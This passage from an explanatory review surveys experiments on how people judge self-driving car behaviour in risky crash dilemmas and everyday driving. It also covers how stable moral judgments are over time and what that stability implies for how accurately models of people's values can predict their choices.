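In the first experiment, 94 people made this choice with the risk equal on both sides, ranging from 10% to 90%. They became less willing to swerve as the risk rose. The effect was fairly small (partial η² = 0.047, a measure of the share of variation explained), but it goes against the expected-loss model. Under that model, if five pedestrians matter more than the driver, raising both risks equally should make people more likely to swerve, because it widens the gap between the expected losses. Perhaps people accept a small risk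 to themselves for the sake of others but protect themselves more as the danger grows.

The second experiment varied the risks to the driver and the pedestrians separately, setting each at 10%, 50% or 90%. The 276 participants were more willing to swerve when the driver's risk was low (partial η² = 0.333) and when the pedestrians' risk was high (partial η² = 0.275). The two risks also interacted (partial η² = 0.076).

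In a third experiment, 111 people judged how high the pedestrians' risk would have to be before the car should swerve. This threshold rose linearly with the driver's risk, as the expected-loss model predicts, and the slope was less than one. Participants would therefore swerve even when each pedestrian faced a somewhat lower risk than the driver. A slope below one is a lenient test of how they valued the pedestrians, because the slope would be only 0.2 if they valued the driver and the five pedestrians equally.

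Krügel and Uhl studied much smaller risks in a representative survey of 1,807 people in Germany. Each participant moved a self-driving car sideways between two other cars, choosing from 99 positions. The overall chance of a collision was lowest in the middle, and any collision would kill everyone involved. With one person in each of the other cars, participants put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. As the number of people in one car rose from one to five, the fitted position shifted about nine steps away from that car.

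Participants therefore accepted a higher chance of some collision to make the deadliest one less likely. They did much the same when they imagined being inside the self-driving car. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92% knew that the middle was safest for them, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the result.

A Moral Machine model that picks the larger group could predict the direction of the shift but not its size. To predict the size, even an expected-loss model would need the exact collision probability at each position. Participants saw bars representing the risk and knew only that it was very small, so a modeller cannot tell what probabilities they had in mind.

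### Ordinary driving and the driver's character

Most driving decisions don't involve choosing a victim. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) tested the agent, deed and consequence model of how people judge everyday driving, in which people consider the driver's character and intentions (the agent), whether the driver follows the rules (the deed), and what happens as a result (the consequence). These three parts draw on virtue ethics, rule-based ethics and consequentialism, respectively.

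The 274 participants had at least a master's degree in philosophy. Each read two short stories and rated the driver's behaviour from 1 to 10 for moral acceptability. In one story, a caring or abusive parent drives a child to school. The parent either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In the other, a man who is kind or cruel to a stray dog drives his mother's cat to the vet. Each story had eight versions, one for each combination of driver, deed and outcome.

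All three factors affected the ratings. Across both stories, following the rules accounted for about 10% of the variance, the driver's character for 5% and the outcome for 4%. The model fitted the cat story poorly, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the school story, and the corresponding figures were 12%, 15% and 4%. Leaving out a story because the model fits it badly makes the model look better, so the results for both stories probably better indicate how well it would predict ratings in a new situation.

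The factors also interacted. These are the average ratings in the school story:

| | Breaks the rule | Follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bad driver | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Good driver | 4.6 | 7.8 |

Following the rule raised the rating by 1.8 points for a bad driver and 3.2 for a good one. An additive model based on the other three ratings would predict 6.4 for the good driver who follows the rule, which is 1.4 points too low. Similarly, a good outcome raised the rating by 2.1 points for good drivers but only 0.8 for bad ones.

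*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) used slightly adapted versions of the same stories with 457 professional ethicists, of whom 231 read text and 226 watched animated videos. In a second experiment, 146 students watched clips from five stories on a 360-degree screen. The table shows how much each factor changed the ratings, with effect sizes in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) in brackets. The students' figures are for their personal ratings.

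| Change in the story | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | Students, 360-degree screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good driver instead of bad | +1.06 (0.50) | +3.72 (1.88) | +3.27 (1.16) |
| Follows the rule instead of breaking it | −1.37 (−0.69) | +1.66 (0.84) | +0.88 (0.31) |
| Good outcome instead of bad | +1.97 (0.99) | +0.13 (0.07) | +0.73 (0.26) |

Only the driver's character had a clear effect in the expected direction in all three groups. How the researchers presented the stories mattered far more here than in the crash dilemmas of Sütfeld and colleagues. One reason may be that the videos opened with striking scenes of cruelty, which could have distracted viewers from a minor collision later.

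The ethicists in the text group gave higher ratings to drivers who broke the rules, although the philosophers in 2025 had done the opposite with nearly the same stories. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have seen offences such as passing a stop sign as breaches of convention rather than moral wrongs, but they say they have no compelling explanation. An estimate of the effect of rule-following based on the 2025 ratings would have been in the wrong direction for the 2026 readers.

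Knowing which moral theory someone prefers did not help much with prediction either. Neither paper found that this preference significantly changed how the three factors affected ratings overall. Students who favoured rule-based ethics even rated rule-following drivers slightly lower than rule-breaking ones, but this may be an artefact of which clips they saw. The researchers left out the versions in which all three factors were good or all three were bad. In the remaining clips, two-thirds of the rule-breakers were good people, compared with one-third of the rule-followers, so a comparison that did not correct for character would make rule-breaking look better.

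The Moral Machine leaves out most of these factors. It identifies some potential victims as doctors or criminals but has no feature for the driver's character. It includes whether pedestrians obey the signal but not whether the car breaks a traffic law, a factor that Gros and colleagues included in their model. Its outcomes are all deaths, so its weights cannot show how people would judge a minor collision or a late arrival.

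But a modeller could not simply add the new factors to a crash model. All the drivers in these stories were human, and it is unclear what would count as a self-driving car's character. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that its driving style, such as how it accelerates or gives way at junctions, could play this role. Participants also knew the outcome before they rated the driver, and Pflanzer and colleagues point out that people may judge an unlucky driver as more reckless than a lucky one who took the same risk. A car has to act before the outcome is known, so a model of what people want it to do should use ratings of risky decisions made without that information.

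### The same question on another day

If people answer the same dilemma differently from one day to the next, even an accurate model of their values will mispredict some of their answers. The evidence on how often people change their answers comes from other kinds of dilemma.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had people rate six dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, then rate them again six to eight days later. The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66. On average, 14% of participants moved from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other.

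For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants did this in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

In the second study, participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on average when nearly everyone agreed about who should get the kidney. They were less consistent on the three controversial choices:

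| Controversial choice | Answers favouring the more popular patient | How often a person gave their usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 63% | 86% |
| Second | 53% | 86% |
| Third | 72% | 88% |

For the second choice, a model can therefore be at most 53% accurate if it has no information about the person, and at most 86% accurate if it has everyone's usual answer. To exceed 86%, it would have to predict when people will depart from their usual answer.

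The true ceilings for personal models may be a little lower, because counting the more frequent answer makes people look more consistent than they are. Someone who flipped a coin each of the 20 times they saw a choice would, on average, give their more frequent answer about 59% of the time.

A retest with only two answers gives a rougher estimate. If people give their usual answer with probability $s$ each time, independently, the chance that their two answers differ is

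$$P(\text{different}) = 2s(1-s)$$

If 14% of people switch sides and everyone is equally consistent, $s$ is about 92%. If most people never change their minds and the rest answer at random, the average $s$ is 86%. For the results of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, the ceiling for a personal model is therefore roughly 86% to 92%, ignoring people who chose the midpoint.

If crash dilemmas are similar to the choices Boerstler and colleagues studied, much of the disagreement in the Moral Machine reflects lasting differences between people. But they warn that choices about self-driving cars might give very different results. Their samples were also small, and they analysed only people who had answered at least half the questions, who may be more careful than most.

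Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time on average. Some of this disagreement came from limited data rather than from people changing their minds. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed only 89% of the time, because 60 answers were not enough to learn the rule exactly.

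Models of two different people agreed 73% of the time, so people seem to resemble their past selves only slightly more than they resemble strangers. This comparison probably understates how consistent people are. The researchers trained each model on all of a person's sessions when comparing different people, but on only one session when comparing a person with their past self, and models trained on less data tend to disagree more.

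People changed their answers most often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar totals. They also took longer to give answers that differed from their usual one. For the second controversial choice, for example, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. The logistic choice rule predicts more switching in close decisions, but the switching makes weights harder to estimate because close decisions reveal the most about how a person trades one feature against another. Some people who switch may be indifferent, and might have chosen equal treatment if offered it.
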